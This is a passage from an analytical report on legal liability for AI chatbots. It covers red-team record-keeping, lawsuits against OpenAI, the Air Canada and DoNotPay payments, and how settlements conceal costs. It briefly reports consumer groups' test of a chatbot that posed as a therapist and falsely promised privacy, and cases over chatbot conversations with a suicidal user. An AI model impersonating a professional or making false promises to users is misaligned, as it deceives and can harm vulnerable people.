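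A company that avoids testing can still face evidence against it. Air Canada lost its case even though no test record was used against it, and courts can hold a company responsible for risks it should have known about. The Raine family and OpenAI are arguing over conversations that existed whether or not anyone had red-teamed the chatbot. Outsiders also run tests. According to Jones, the states' filing in the Character.AI bankruptcy describes how two consumer groups tested a chatbot that posed as a therapist and promised to keep everything private.

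Nobody appears to have measured whether companies test less because they fear lawsuits. The fear may affect what testers write down more than whether they test. That would still do damage, because developers cannot reproduce a failure that a tester mentioned only in a phone call.

### How often companies are sued, and for how much

Lawsuits against the largest developers are becoming common. In one week of October 2026, eight states and five sets of private plaintiffs sued OpenAI, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states accuse the company of harming children and misleading adults, among other things. The states coordinated their actions, share the same lawyers and used long identical passages, so their eight suits are not independent pieces of evidence that ChatGPT is dangerous. The 33 coordinated cases in California also share a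 defendant and several legal questions, so one ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product could strengthen or weaken many of them.

The known payments over chatbots' behaviour, C$812 from Air Canada and $193,000 from DoNotPay, are much smaller than the headlines suggest. These figures leave out lawyers' fees and staff time, which could easily exceed the payment in a small case. The cases that could cost far more have either ended in confidential settlements or are still under way. Averaging the known payments would therefore greatly underestimate what a death might cost a company, and the sums plaintiffs demand are a poor guide to what courts will award.

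Settlements also do not establish who was right, since a company may settle because its red-team records are damaging, a trial would be expensive, or it does not want a grieving parent to testify against it. Small disputes are even less visible, because a deployer that refunds a customer after a wrong answer usually leaves no public record.

Nearly all the large suits concern general-purpose or companion chatbots offered by the companies that developed them. The bank's assistant is more likely to lead to a claim like Moffatt's, over a fee or a refund, but a conversation with a suicidal customer could expose the bank to a claim like the Raines'. Insurers have records of the settlements they pay for, and publishing them could eventually allow a better estimate of both risks.
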